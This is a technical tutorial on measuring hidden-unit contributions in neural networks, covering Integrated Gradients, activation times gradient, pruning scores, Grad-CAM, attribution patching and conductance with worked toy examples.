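# Measuring what hidden units contribute to a neural network's output: Integrated Gradients and activation times gradient

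## Background: what it means for a hidden unit to contribute

An attribution method divides a neural network's output for one input among the quantities used to compute it. Two such methods, Integrated Gradients and activation times gradient, came from work on input features, such as pixels or words. Researchers have since applied them to hidden units, the numbers a network computes between input and output. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, used a version of Integrated Gradients to find which internal filters of an image classifier account for its choice of label, and did the same for a network that classifies reviews as favourable or unfavourable. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, studied groups of hidden units that act together in image classifiers and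 models of the retina.

A hidden unit's contribution is the share of the output, or of the output's change from some reference point, that a method assigns to the unit for one input. Different methods assign different shares. Only experiments can show whether a share predicts the effect of removing the unit.

### Units, targets and gradients

A network takes in a list of numbers $x$ (for an image, the brightness values of its pixels) and passes it through a series of layers. In a simple layer, each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. The image classifiers discussed here usually use the ReLU (rectified linear unit) as the nonlinear function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Training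 sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed, so only the activations vary from input to input.

Pick one hidden layer and write $h$ for its whole list of activations and $h_j$ for a single one. Let $H$ stand for all the arithmetic up to and including that layer, and $G$ for all the arithmetic after it. Then

$$h = H(x), \qquad y = G(h) = G(H(x)).$$

The target $y$ is the single number that the analyst wants to explain. A classifier has one output for each label, so the analyst has to choose a target. A common choice is the logit of the top label, which is that label's score before the final step that turns scores into probabilities. Melander and colleagues used the top logit for their main image classifier. Their code also offers the sum of the few highest logits and the entropy of the output, a measure of how uncertain the prediction is. For a retina model, whose outputs are the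 firing rates of several cells, they used the improbability of the joint response. The choice of target affects a unit's measured contribution, because the same unit can raise the logit for one label and lower the logit for another.

The derivative $\partial y / \partial h_j$ is the rate at which the target changes when $h_j$ alone changes by a tiny amount, and the gradient is the list of these rates for the whole layer. Standard software computes all of them in one backward pass. In ablation, the experimenter replaces a unit's activation with a reference value, often zero, and recomputes everything after it. This is a large change, while the gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimal one, so the two can disagree wherever $G$ is nonlinear.

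A toy network makes these terms concrete. It has two inputs, $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, and three hidden units:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) = 2, \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2) = 5, \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2) = 7.$$

The target is $y = 4h_1 - h_2 + 0 \cdot h_3 = 3$.

### Attribution to the input

Contributions are easy to define in a linear model. *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, a post on The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, explains that analysts multiply each coefficient by the value of its feature, and the products add up to the prediction apart from the constant term. The toy network is linear as long as its three ReLUs stay on, when it reduces to $y = 3x_1 - 6x_2$. The first input then contributes 9 and the second −6, which add up to the output of 3.

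A deep network has no fixed coefficients. The nearest equivalent is the gradient with respect to the input, but multiplying it by the input values works badly under saturation, a common condition in which the output depends heavily on the input but a tiny change to the input has almost no effect. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog gives the example of an image classifier that correctly labeled a photograph of a fireboat with a score of 0.999961. Gradient times pixel value, summed over the whole picture, came to only 0.000046. The reason is that, as the photograph's brightness increases from black to full strength, the score rises steeply while the picture is still very dark and is flat beyond about a fifth of full brightness. Saturation also occurs in hidden layers.

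Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with saturation by collecting gradients along the whole way from a reference input to the actual one. Their formula for input feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

Here $x'$ is the baseline, a reference input, such as an all-black image, that represents the absence of whatever the analyst wants to credit. As $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient along that line, and the factor in front is the change in feature $i$ from the baseline to the input. Software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues give a range of 20 to 300 gradient computations for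 this sum.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" gives a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient times input attributes nothing to $x$, even though $f$ has risen by 1 from its value at the baseline $x' = 0$. Integrated Gradients instead averages the gradient between 0 and 2, which is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second. Multiplying the average of one half by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, equal to the full increase in $f$.

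The match is no accident of the example. Integrated Gradients has a property called completeness, which means that the attributions sum to the target at the input minus the target at the baseline:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = y(x) - y(x').$$

Sundararajan and colleagues used properties like this one to justify the formula because they distrusted the available experiments. If blanking out the pixels with the highest attributions lowers the score, the attributions may be right, or the score may have dropped because the network was never trained on images altered in this way. They also claimed that only their method satisfies a short list of such properties, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, point out that later work found counterexamples.

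### Why activation alone is a poor guide

For hidden units there is a tempting shortcut, which is to treat the most active units as the most important. Dhamdhere and colleagues observed that many papers on deep learning had done this, or had used activation multiplied by gradient. In the toy network, activation gives a thoroughly misleading ranking:

| Unit | Activation | Gradient of $y$ | $y$ after setting the unit to 0 | Change in $y$ |
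|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 2 | 4 | −5 | −8 |
| $h_2$ | 5 | −1 | 8 | +5 |
| $h_3$ | 7 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The most active unit, $h_3$, has no effect on the target. The next most active, $h_2$, lowers the target, and removing it raises $y$ from 3 to 8. Only $h_1$ raises the target, and it has the lowest activation. A ReLU never produces a negative number, so you can't tell from a unit's activation whether it raises or lowers the target. That depends on the weights that come after the unit, which are part of $G$.

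Trained image classifiers behave in the same way. Most of those discussed here are convolutional networks, in which a channel is a set of hidden units that apply the same filter at different positions of the image. In ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, Melander and colleagues found positive and negative contributions in the same channel, although every activation was zero or above. A strongly active unit could inhibit the output. They also note that activation maps can mislead because a filter that responds to edges or textures does so anywhere in the image, including places unrelated to the labeled object, and all of that activity looks alike in the map.

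Dhamdhere and colleagues measured how well a filter's activation predicts its effect on an image classifier's output. They took 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and ablated individual filters by setting the bias to minus infinity, which forces the ReLU to output zero at every position. For each ablation they recorded how far the logit of the top label dropped. The correlation between a filter's activation and this drop was 0.07. They appear to have tested only the ten most active filters for each photograph. Such a narrow range tends to lower a correlation, so 0.07 is a shaky estimate for the whole network. It still damages the case for using activation as a score, because an analyst would look at the most active filters.

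### Receptive field and projective field

Neuroscientists met the same difficulty with living cells. For decades, the main thing they could measure was a neuron's receptive field, the pattern of stimulation that drives it. In *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing*, Sejnowski and Lehky (1987) used an artificial network to show how little the receptive field may reveal. They trained the network to compute a surface's curvature from its shading, using 2,000 images of smooth curved surfaces. It had 122 input units, 27 hidden units and 24 output units. After about 40,000 presentations, its outputs had an average correlation of 0.9 with the correct values.

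Most of the hidden units developed elongated, oriented receptive fields, although the training images contained no sharp edges. Cells in the visual cortex have similar receptive fields, and were usually thought to detect the edges of objects. The hidden units' purpose became clear from their connections to the output layer. Some supplied the direction in which the surface curved most, others indicated whether it was convex or concave, and a few seemed to carry the ratio between its two main curvatures. Sejnowski and Lehky wrote that a hidden cell's function was "only revealed when its outputs were examined", and they proposed the term projective field for a unit's pattern of effects on later stages. Lehky and Sejnowski repeated the argument in *Network model of shape-from-shading* (1988), which later authors usually cite for the terms receptive field and projective field.

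Both ideas have a direct translation into derivatives. In a nonlinear layered model, the receptive field of a unit is the gradient of its activation with respect to the stimulus, as *Derivatives and inverse of cascaded linear+nonlinear neural models* sets out. In the notation used here, that is the list of values $\partial h_j / \partial x_i$ over all inputs $i$. The projective field covers a unit's effect on every output, and choosing a target narrows it to one number, $\partial y / \partial h_j$. The chain rule of calculus joins the two:

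$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

Each term of the sum is the part of the input's influence that passes through one hidden unit. In the toy network, the influence of $x_2$ is $4 \cdot (-1)$ through $h_1$, $(-1) \cdot 2$ through $h_2$ and $0 \cdot 1$ through $h_3$, which gives the −6 found earlier. $h_3$ has a nonzero receptive field, but its projective field onto this target is zero, so no influence passes through it. A unit that did not respond to the input would also pass no influence, even if its outgoing weights were strong.

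Melander and colleagues define a unit's contribution as the composition of its receptive field and its projective field, and this definition fits the other methods in this family reasonably well. Some methods multiply the derivative of the unit with respect to the input by the derivative of the target with respect to the unit. Others use the unit's activation to represent the input's effect on the unit, and multiply it by the derivative of the target. The methods also differ in whether they evaluate the derivatives at the actual input or at many points along a path to it.

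Neither field is a fixed property of a unit. In *The Projective Field of Retinal Bipolar Cells*, Asari and Meister stimulated single bipolar cells, which sit midway through the salamander retina, and recorded from many of the ganglion cells that form the retina's output. The strength of a bipolar cell's effect, and even its sign, changed with the visual context. One more ReLU can produce a similar effect in an artificial network. If the toy target were $\mathrm{ReLU}(4h_1 - h_2)$, its value for the input $(3, 1)$ would still be 3, and its derivative with respect to $h_1$ would be 4. For the input $(3, 2)$, the activations are $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 7$, so the sum inside the ReLU is negative and the derivative is zero. A contribution is therefore specific to one unit on one input, and a claim that a channel matters for pandas in general refers to an average over many pictures of pandas.

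### What changes when the method moves inward

The formula for Integrated Gradients treats $x$ as a list of numbers that can be set independently. An experimenter can blacken one pixel and leave its neighbours alone, and the result is still a valid input, though it may look unlike any photograph in the training set. Hidden activations lack this independence because $H$ computes all of them from the same $x$. Suppose the two inputs of the toy network are pixel brightnesses, which are never negative. Then $h_2 = x_1 + 2x_2$ is zero only when both pixels are black, and in that case $h_1$ is also zero. Setting $h_2$ to zero while $h_1$ stays at 2 therefore gives $G$ a pair of activations that no image can produce. The same problem can arise along a path from a reference state to the actual one. When the input moves in a straight line, the hidden activations generally follow a curve, and a straight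 line between the same two hidden states may pass through states that no input can produce.

A hidden layer also lacks an obvious counterpart to the black image. Sundararajan and colleagues could use a natural baseline because most networks have some input for which the prediction is neutral. Biases can keep a ReLU unit active even when the image is completely black, so zero is not necessarily the equivalent baseline for a hidden unit. Melander and colleagues define the reference activation $h'$ as the layer's response to the baseline input, but say they usually set $h'$ to zero for image classification. The two settings agree only if every unit in the layer outputs zero for the baseline image, and the choice between them can change the scores.

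Finally, the expression $y = G(H(x))$ assumes that the output depends on the input only through $h$. Many modern networks have shortcuts that bypass hidden units. In a transformer, the design behind current language models and some image classifiers, each block adds its result to a running total called the residual stream, which also carries the results of earlier blocks forward. For units inside a block, the target is then a function of both $h$ and the values that bypass it. Melander and colleagues saw this effect in a vision transformer, which kept most of its accuracy when they ablated all the attention units in one block, or all the units in that block's other main component. In such a network, completeness for a hidden layer depends on which units the analyst includes in $h$.

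## Activation times gradient

The simplest gradient-based score for a hidden unit multiplies its activation by the derivative of the target with respect to that activation. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) uses the label "actgrad" for this product, and Melander and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{ActGrad}_j = h_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}.$$

A more general version measures the activation from a reference value $h'_j$:

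$$\mathrm{ActGrad}_j = (h_j - h'_j)\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}.$$

Both versions use the derivative at the actual input, and they agree when $h'_j = 0$. In the toy network, a baseline of zero gives $2 \cdot 4 = 8$ for $h_1$, $5 \cdot (-1) = -5$ for $h_2$ and $7 \cdot 0 = 0$ for $h_3$. Each score equals the amount by which the target falls when that unit is set to zero, and a negative score means the target rises. With a baseline of 1 for every unit, the scores become 4, −4 and 0, which equal the falls when each unit is set to 1.

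### An estimate of what ablation would do

The match between ActGrad and ablation comes from a standard approximation in calculus. Keep every other unit in the layer at its actual value, and let $\varphi(t)$ be the target when unit $j$ has the value $t$. Then $\varphi(h_j)$ is the actual output and $\varphi(h'_j)$ is the output after ablation. If $\varphi$ is smooth, Taylor's theorem gives

$$\varphi(h'_j) = \varphi(h_j) + (h'_j - h_j)\,\varphi'(h_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}(h'_j - h_j)^2\,\varphi''(\xi),$$

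where $\xi$ is some value between $h'_j$ and $h_j$. Rearranging gives the fall in the target caused by ablation:

$$\varphi(h_j) - \varphi(h'_j) = \underbrace{(h_j - h'_j)\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}}_{\mathrm{ActGrad}_j} \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}(h_j - h'_j)^2\,\varphi''(\xi).$$

ActGrad is therefore the first-order estimate of the fall, and the last term is its error. The error grows with the square of the distance between the actual and reference values. ActGrad overestimates the fall when $\varphi$ curves upward and underestimates it when $\varphi$ curves downward.

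ActGrad is exact if the target is a linear function of $h_j$ between the two values. This holds for the last convolutional layer of an image classifier when a single linear layer follows it. Draelos and Carin (2020) point out in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that the linear layer then computes a label's score by summing the products of activation and gradient and adding its bias.

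Networks built from ReLUs need a separate argument, because $\varphi$ then usually consists of straight pieces that meet at kinks. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, dropped the second-order term mainly because it was expensive to compute, but also because ReLUs tend to make it small. That second reason is weaker than it looks. The second derivative is zero along each straight piece and does not exist at a kink, so the formula above fails as soon as a kink lies between the two values. Suppose that $h_j$ is above $h'_j$, that one kink lies between them at $k$, and that the slope is $s_1$ below the kink and $s_2$ above it. Then

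$$\mathrm{ActGrad}_j - \big(\varphi(h_j) - \varphi(h'_j)\big) = (k - h'_j)(s_2 - s_1).$$

The gradient at $h_j$ does not reveal this error, because it measures the slope only on $h_j$'s side of the kink.

### Saturation and thresholds

Dhamdhere and colleagues used two small networks to show how badly the estimate can fail. In the first, the hidden unit is $h = 2x$ and the target is $y = \min(h, 1)$, the saturating function for which gradient times input failed earlier. When $x = 1$, the unit's value is 2 and ActGrad is zero, although setting $h$ to zero lowers the target from 1 to 0.

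The second network's target, $y = \max(h - 1, 0)$, stays at zero until $h$ passes the threshold of 1. At $h = 1.1$ the target is 0.1 and the slope is 1, so ActGrad is 1.1, which is eleven times the 0.1 effect of removing the unit. ActGrad is too large because it extends the slope at $h = 1.1$ back to $h = 0$, where the straight line gives a target of −1 instead of the actual 0.

| Target | $h$ | $y$ | $y$ after setting $h$ to 0 | Fall in $y$ | ActGrad |
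|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(h, 1)$ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $\max(h - 1, 0)$ | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

These examples contain small mistakes, both in the 2018 preprint and in the version that Dhamdhere and colleagues published in 2019. The saturating function is written as a maximum, which is flat below 1 and rises above it, but it should be a minimum. The threshold example uses an input just below 1, where the gradient is 0 and ActGrad would correctly give the unit no credit. The input should be on the other side of the threshold. With these two corrections, the argument holds.

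Each kink is at 1, the baseline is 0, and the slope changes by 1, so the formula for a kink gives an error of −1 in the first case and +1 in the second. With a baseline of 1, no kink lies strictly between the two values, and ActGrad is exact in both cases, giving 0 for the saturated unit and 0.1 for the other. These scores measure the effect of returning the unit to 1 rather than to 0, so their exactness does not make 1 the right baseline.

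Dhamdhere and colleagues add that ActGrad can have the wrong sign. In $y = -h + 3\max(h - 1, 0)$, for example, the unit lowers the target through the first term and raises it through the second, but only when $h$ is above 1. At $h = 1.2$ the target is −0.6, and setting $h$ to zero raises it to 0, so the unit lowers the target by 0.6. But the slope at 1.2 is $-1 + 3 = 2$, so ActGrad gives the unit a credit of $1.2 \times 2 = 2.4$.

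### Pruning

Researchers who wanted to shrink networks arrived at this product long before anyone used it to explain single predictions. At the end of the 1980s, Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, looked for units that a trained network could do without. They defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. Measuring this exactly takes a complete pass through the training examples for every unit, so they imagined a gate $\alpha_j$ that multiplies the unit's output. A gate of 1 leaves the unit alone and a gate of 0 removes it. Their estimate of relevance is

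$$\hat\rho_j = -\left.\frac{\partial E}{\partial \alpha_j}\right|_{\alpha_j = 1},$$

where $E$ is the error. Mozer and Smolensky never wrote this as a product, but the chain rule does so in one step. The later layers receive $\alpha_j h_j$, so the derivative with respect to the gate, at a gate value of 1, equals $h_j\,\partial E/\partial h_j$. Their score is ActGrad with a zero baseline and with $-E$ as the target.

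In one experiment, Mozer and Smolensky trained a small network on a task that it could solve from just one of its four inputs. Over 100 runs, the exact relevance of that input averaged 5.36 and the estimate averaged 0.46, while the other three inputs were close to zero on both measures. The estimate ranked the inputs correctly but was too small by a factor of more than ten for the input that mattered. The units used a squashing function that flattens at both ends, so saturation is a plausible cause, though Mozer and Smolensky did not investigate it. They only needed the ranking, since their procedure removed the least relevant unit and then retrained the network.

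Another experiment shows how much the choice of target matters. The network had to turn its output on if inputs A and B were both on, or if all four inputs were off. One hidden unit learned the general rule, which covered 15 of the 16 possible inputs, and another learned the exception. When the error was the plain difference between actual and desired output, the rule unit scored 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17. When it was the squared difference, the usual choice for training, the rule unit scored 0.029 and the exception unit 0.033, which wrongly ranked the exception unit higher. The derivative of a squared error shrinks as the error shrinks, and the network always learned the exception last. By the end of training, the 15 ordinary cases therefore had almost no gradient left, and the exceptional case dominated the scores.

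Molchanov and colleagues revived the idea for image classifiers in 2016, when they wanted to delete whole channels to make the networks faster. VGG-16, a standard classifier of the time, has 4,224 channels, and testing each one by removing it would have meant thousands of evaluations before every deletion. Their score for a channel with $M$ positions is

$$\Theta = \left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\partial C}{\partial h_m}\,h_m\right|,$$

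where $C$ is the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. They multiplied activation by gradient at each position, averaged the products within the channel, took the absolute value, and then averaged over training images. Positive and negative products can cancel within a channel, but they can't cancel between images.

Taking the absolute value answers an objection that goes back to Optimal Brain Damage, an earlier pruning method by LeCun and colleagues. Once training has converged, the average gradient of the loss is close to zero, so Optimal Brain Damage ignored the first-order term and used the second derivative. Molchanov and colleagues replied that the product of activation and gradient averages to zero over the training set because positive and negative values cancel, but the values for individual images can still be large. If these values follow a normal distribution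 with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, their average absolute value is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$. A unit can therefore matter a good deal to individual predictions even if its average first-order effect on the loss is zero.

Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues later squared the product instead of taking its absolute value, in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019). They also placed a gate with a fixed value of 1 after each channel, an idea they credited to Mozer, so that the derivative with respect to the gate gave the score directly. A version with the second-order term did slightly better, but the first-order version was much faster. Such first-order estimates have since become the most common way to measure the change in loss, according to *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023).

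Absolute values and squares suit pruning, where the engineer wants to know which channels can be removed with little effect. They don't work for explaining a prediction, because they discard the sign, which shows whether a unit raised or lowered the target. Pruning scores also concern the loss over many examples, while a contribution usually concerns one logit on one input.

### Grad-CAM

Melander and colleagues cite Grad-CAM as their source for ActGrad, but Grad-CAM does its multiplication in a different order. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, wanted a heat map of the regions in an image that support a given label. For each channel $k$ they first averaged the gradient over all $Z$ positions, and then used the average as a weight for the whole channel:

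$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{p} \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_{k,p}}, \qquad \text{map at position } p = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k\,h_{k,p}\Big).$$

The sum over channels combines all units at a position, and the ReLU sets negative totals to zero. The result is a score for each position in the image, but not for individual units.

Averaging the gradients first can change which positions appear to support the label, even before these last two steps. Suppose a channel has activations of 3 and 1 at two positions, and the gradients there are −1 and 3. The element-by-element products are −3 and 3, so the more active position lowers the target. The average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM's weighted activations are 3 and 1, and the more active position appears to support the label more strongly. Draelos and Carin made this criticism of Grad-CAM and proposed HiResCAM, which multiplies first and then adds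 up the channels, so its map is a sum of ActGrad scores.

ActGrad and Grad-CAM still differ after summing over the positions of a channel. In the example, the ActGrad scores sum to 0 and the Grad-CAM values sum to 4. In general, the gap between the two sums is the number of positions times the covariance of activation and gradient across the channel, which is zero if the gradient is the same everywhere. Draelos and Carin prove that the gradient is uniform in this way at the last convolutional layer of a network that averages each channel over the image and then applies one linear layer. ResNet-50 ends this way, so the distinction does not matter for its last convolutional layer, but it does for the earlier layers that Melander and colleagues also studied.

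### Attribution patching

Language model researchers use ActGrad with a baseline taken from a second prompt. Their exact experiment is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one controlled way, such as a swapped name, copies one component's activation from one run into the other, and measures how the output changes. Attribution patching estimates this change for all components at once. In the notation of Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, $a_i$ is the activation of component $i$ on the first prompt and $a'_i$ its activation on the second. The estimate is

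$$g_i = (a'_i - a_i)\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i}.$$

This is ActGrad with the second prompt's activation as the baseline and the sign reversed, because patching experiments usually report the change in the output rather than the fall. A component can be a single unit or a whole attention head, for which the dot product sums the products for all its units. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, trace the approximation to Molchanov's pruning work, to a similar score by Figurnov and colleagues, and to Neel Nanda, who named the method.

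The second prompt supplies a value that the component actually takes, which zero may not be, but it doesn't make the output linear. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, examined a connection for which the estimate was far too large. As they gradually moved the connection's value from the original to the patched one, the output followed a curve that bent downward, so the slope at the start exaggerated the increase.

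Some researchers evaluate the gradient on the first prompt and others on the second, but neither choice is reliable. In the threshold example, the slope at $h = 0$ is zero, so an estimate from that end misses the small real effect, while an estimate from the other end exaggerates it. In the saturation example, the slope at $h = 0$ is 1, so the estimated effect is 2 when the real effect is 1.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error in models with between 124 million and 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7 to 69 percent of the range of true effects across fourteen combinations of model and task. For a component with several units, the leading term of the error is $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\mathsf T} H \delta$, where $\delta$ is the change in activation and $H$ is the matrix of second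 derivatives of the output. The curvature described by $H$ came mainly from the layers after the component and had almost no correlation (0.04) with the curvature of the component's own activation function.

Calculating the second-order term takes one extra backward pass, and adding it usually made the estimate more accurate. On a task where the model must pick the right name, the estimate's error fell from 18 to 12 percent for GPT-2 but rose from 22 to 47 percent for Pythia-410M, because the change in activation was too large for a second-order approximation. Splitting that change into five smaller steps brought the error for Pythia-410M down to 18 percent.

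On a single prompt, the estimates for many components are also wrong in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this by patching a small sample of components, finding the median error, and shifting all the unmeasured estimates by that amount. On Gemma-2-9B this reduced the average error by 17 to 26 percent, compared with spending the same computing time on exactly measuring the components with the largest estimates. Relevance patching, as described in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), still multiplies the activation difference by a gradient, but changes the rules the backward pass uses to compute that gradient.

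### Noise and cost

Saturation and thresholds are errors of a predictable kind. A gradient taken at one point can also be erratic. Suppose that

$$y = h + 0.01\sin(1000h).$$

On a graph this looks like a straight line, and changing $h$ from about 1 to zero lowers the target by about 1. But the slope is $1 + 10\cos(1000h)$, which swings between −9 and 11 as $h$ changes by a few thousandths, and ActGrad swings with it. A ReLU network can produce a similar ripple from short straight pieces. When a small change in the input turns a later ReLU on or off, the gradient can jump even though the output does not.

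Melander and colleagues warn that ActGrad is prone to such fluctuations, and they chose Integrated Gradients with ten steps as their standard method. Draelos and Carin say that gradients carried back to the pixels look like white noise, and they report less noise for methods that stop at a late layer. This suggests that ActGrad is noisier for early hidden layers than for late ones, since more ReLUs lie between an early layer and the output. Mozer and Smolensky had already seen their derivative fluctuate strongly during training, and they smoothed it with a running average that weighted the previous estimate by 0.8 and the new derivative by 0.2. Pruning methods can also average over thousands of images, but an explanation of one prediction has only one input, so any averaging has to use nearby or intermediate points.

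ActGrad remains popular because it needs little computation. One forward pass and one backward pass give the activations and derivatives for every layer, and each unit's score then takes one multiplication. Taking the baseline from a second prompt adds one forward pass, regardless of the number of units. Ablation needs a separate forward pass for each unit, and Kramár and colleagues put the number of candidates in the largest language models at billions or more.

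A common compromise is to score every component with the gradient and then run exact experiments on a short list of those with high scores. This catches units whose scores are too high, like the one in the threshold example, but misses saturated units, because their near-zero scores keep them off the list.

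## Conductance: Integrated Gradients routed through a hidden layer

In 2018 Dhamdhere and colleagues extended Integrated Gradients to hidden units. Their score, conductance, assigns credit to the saturated units that activation times gradient misses. They described it informally as the flow of an Integrated Gradients attribution through a unit.

### Dividing an attribution among hidden units

The formula for Integrated Gradients contains the derivative of the target with respect to input feature $i$. If every route from the input to the target passes through the hidden layer, the chain rule splits this derivative into one term for each hidden unit:

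$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \sum_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

Both derivatives take their values at the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ on the input path. Moving the sum outside the integral gives $\mathrm{IG}_i = \sum_j C_{ij}$, where

$$C_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

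$C_{ij}$ is the part of feature $i$'s attribution that passes through unit $j$. These numbers form a table with a row for each input feature and a column for each hidden unit. The sum of a row is the feature's ordinary Integrated Gradients attribution, and the sum of a column is the unit's conductance:

$$\mathrm{Cond}_j = \sum_i C_{ij}.$$

The toy network from the background section has inputs $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$ and the target $y = 4h_1 - h_2$. With a baseline of zero, its ReLUs stay on along the whole path, so the gradients are constant and each entry is a product. For example, the entry for $x_1$ and $h_1$ is $3 \cdot 4 \cdot 1 = 12$.

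| | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Attribution to the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 12 | −3 | 0 | 9 |
| $x_2$ | −4 | −2 | 0 | −6 |
| Conductance | 8 | −5 | 0 | 3 |

The row totals and the column totals both add up to 3, the change in the target from the baseline, so conductance inherits completeness from Integrated Gradients. The conductances of 8, −5 and 0 also match the ActGrad scores for this network. The scores match whenever the target is a linear function of the hidden layer along the path, because each unit's conductance is then its weight times its change in activation.

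Conductance also gives the true effects in the saturation and threshold examples on which ActGrad failed, scoring the saturated unit 1 and the unit just past its threshold 0.1. But these examples are easy tests because each layer contains only one unit. Completeness forces that unit's score to equal the whole change in the target, so any complete method would give the same answer. Complete methods can disagree only when a layer has several units to divide the change among.

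### A path through the hidden layer

Conductance was awkward to compute in the form that Dhamdhere and colleagues gave it. They had to add several gradient operators to their software, and the calculation scaled so poorly that they limited one experiment to 100 images. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) suggests that this difficulty arises because standard software efficiently finds the derivatives of one output with respect to many inputs, but the table requires the derivatives of many hidden units with respect to many inputs.

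Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, removed the difficulty by proving that conductance is a path integral over the hidden layer. Their proof starts from the definition:

$$\mathrm{Cond}_j = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

On the input path, feature $i$ has the value $x_i(\alpha) = x'_i + \alpha(x_i - x'_i)$. Its rate of change $dx_i/d\alpha$ is therefore $x_i - x'_i$ at every point, and one can replace the other:

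$$\mathrm{Cond}_j = \sum_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{dx_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha .$$

The next step moves the sum inside the integral. The factor $\partial y/\partial h_j$ is the same for every input feature, so it can stay outside the sum:

$$\mathrm{Cond}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}\left(\sum_i \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{dx_i}{d\alpha}\right)d\alpha .$$

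By the chain rule, the expression in brackets is the rate at which $h_j$ changes as the input moves along its path. This gives

$$\mathrm{Cond}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{dh_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha .$$

This formula no longer sums over input features. It is the general formula for Integrated Gradients along a path of any shape, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) had given for inputs in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*. Here the path is the one the hidden layer's activations follow as the input moves in a straight line from $x'$ to $x$. Shrikumar and colleagues named this version Neuron Integrated Gradients, but it is the same quantity as conductance.

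A small network shows how the integral divides credit. It has one input, which goes from 0 to 1, and two hidden units whose product is the target:

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, 2x - 1), \qquad y = h_1 h_2 .$$

At the baseline $y = 0$, and at $x = 1$ both units equal 1, so $y = 1$. The derivative of a product with respect to one factor is the other factor, so $\partial y/\partial h_1 = h_2$ and $\partial y/\partial h_2 = h_1$. During the first half of the path $h_2$ is zero and does not move, so neither unit earns anything. During the second half $h_1$ rises at a rate of 1 and $h_2$ at a rate of 2:

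$$\mathrm{Cond}_1 = \int_{0.5}^{1} (2\alpha - 1)\cdot 1\,d\alpha = 0.25, \qquad \mathrm{Cond}_2 = \int_{0.5}^{1} \alpha \cdot 2\,d\alpha = 0.75 .$$

The two conductances sum to 1, as they should. The units have the same final activation and play the same role in the product, yet $h_2$ gets three times the credit of $h_1$. Half of the increase in $h_1$ happens while $h_2$ is still zero, so it has no effect on the target, whereas $h_2$ rises only when $h_1$ is already at least 0.5. Conductance therefore depends on the order in which units become active between the baseline and the input, as well as on their state at the input. Other methods divide the same output differently.

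### Why the path bends

In this network the hidden activations move from $(0, 0)$ to $(0.5, 0)$, then turn towards $(1, 1)$ when a ReLU switches on. A trained network has thousands of ReLUs, which switch on and off at different points of the input path, and units in later layers can level off while others are still rising. Each of these events alters the relative rates at which the activations grow, which changes the direction of the hidden layer's path.

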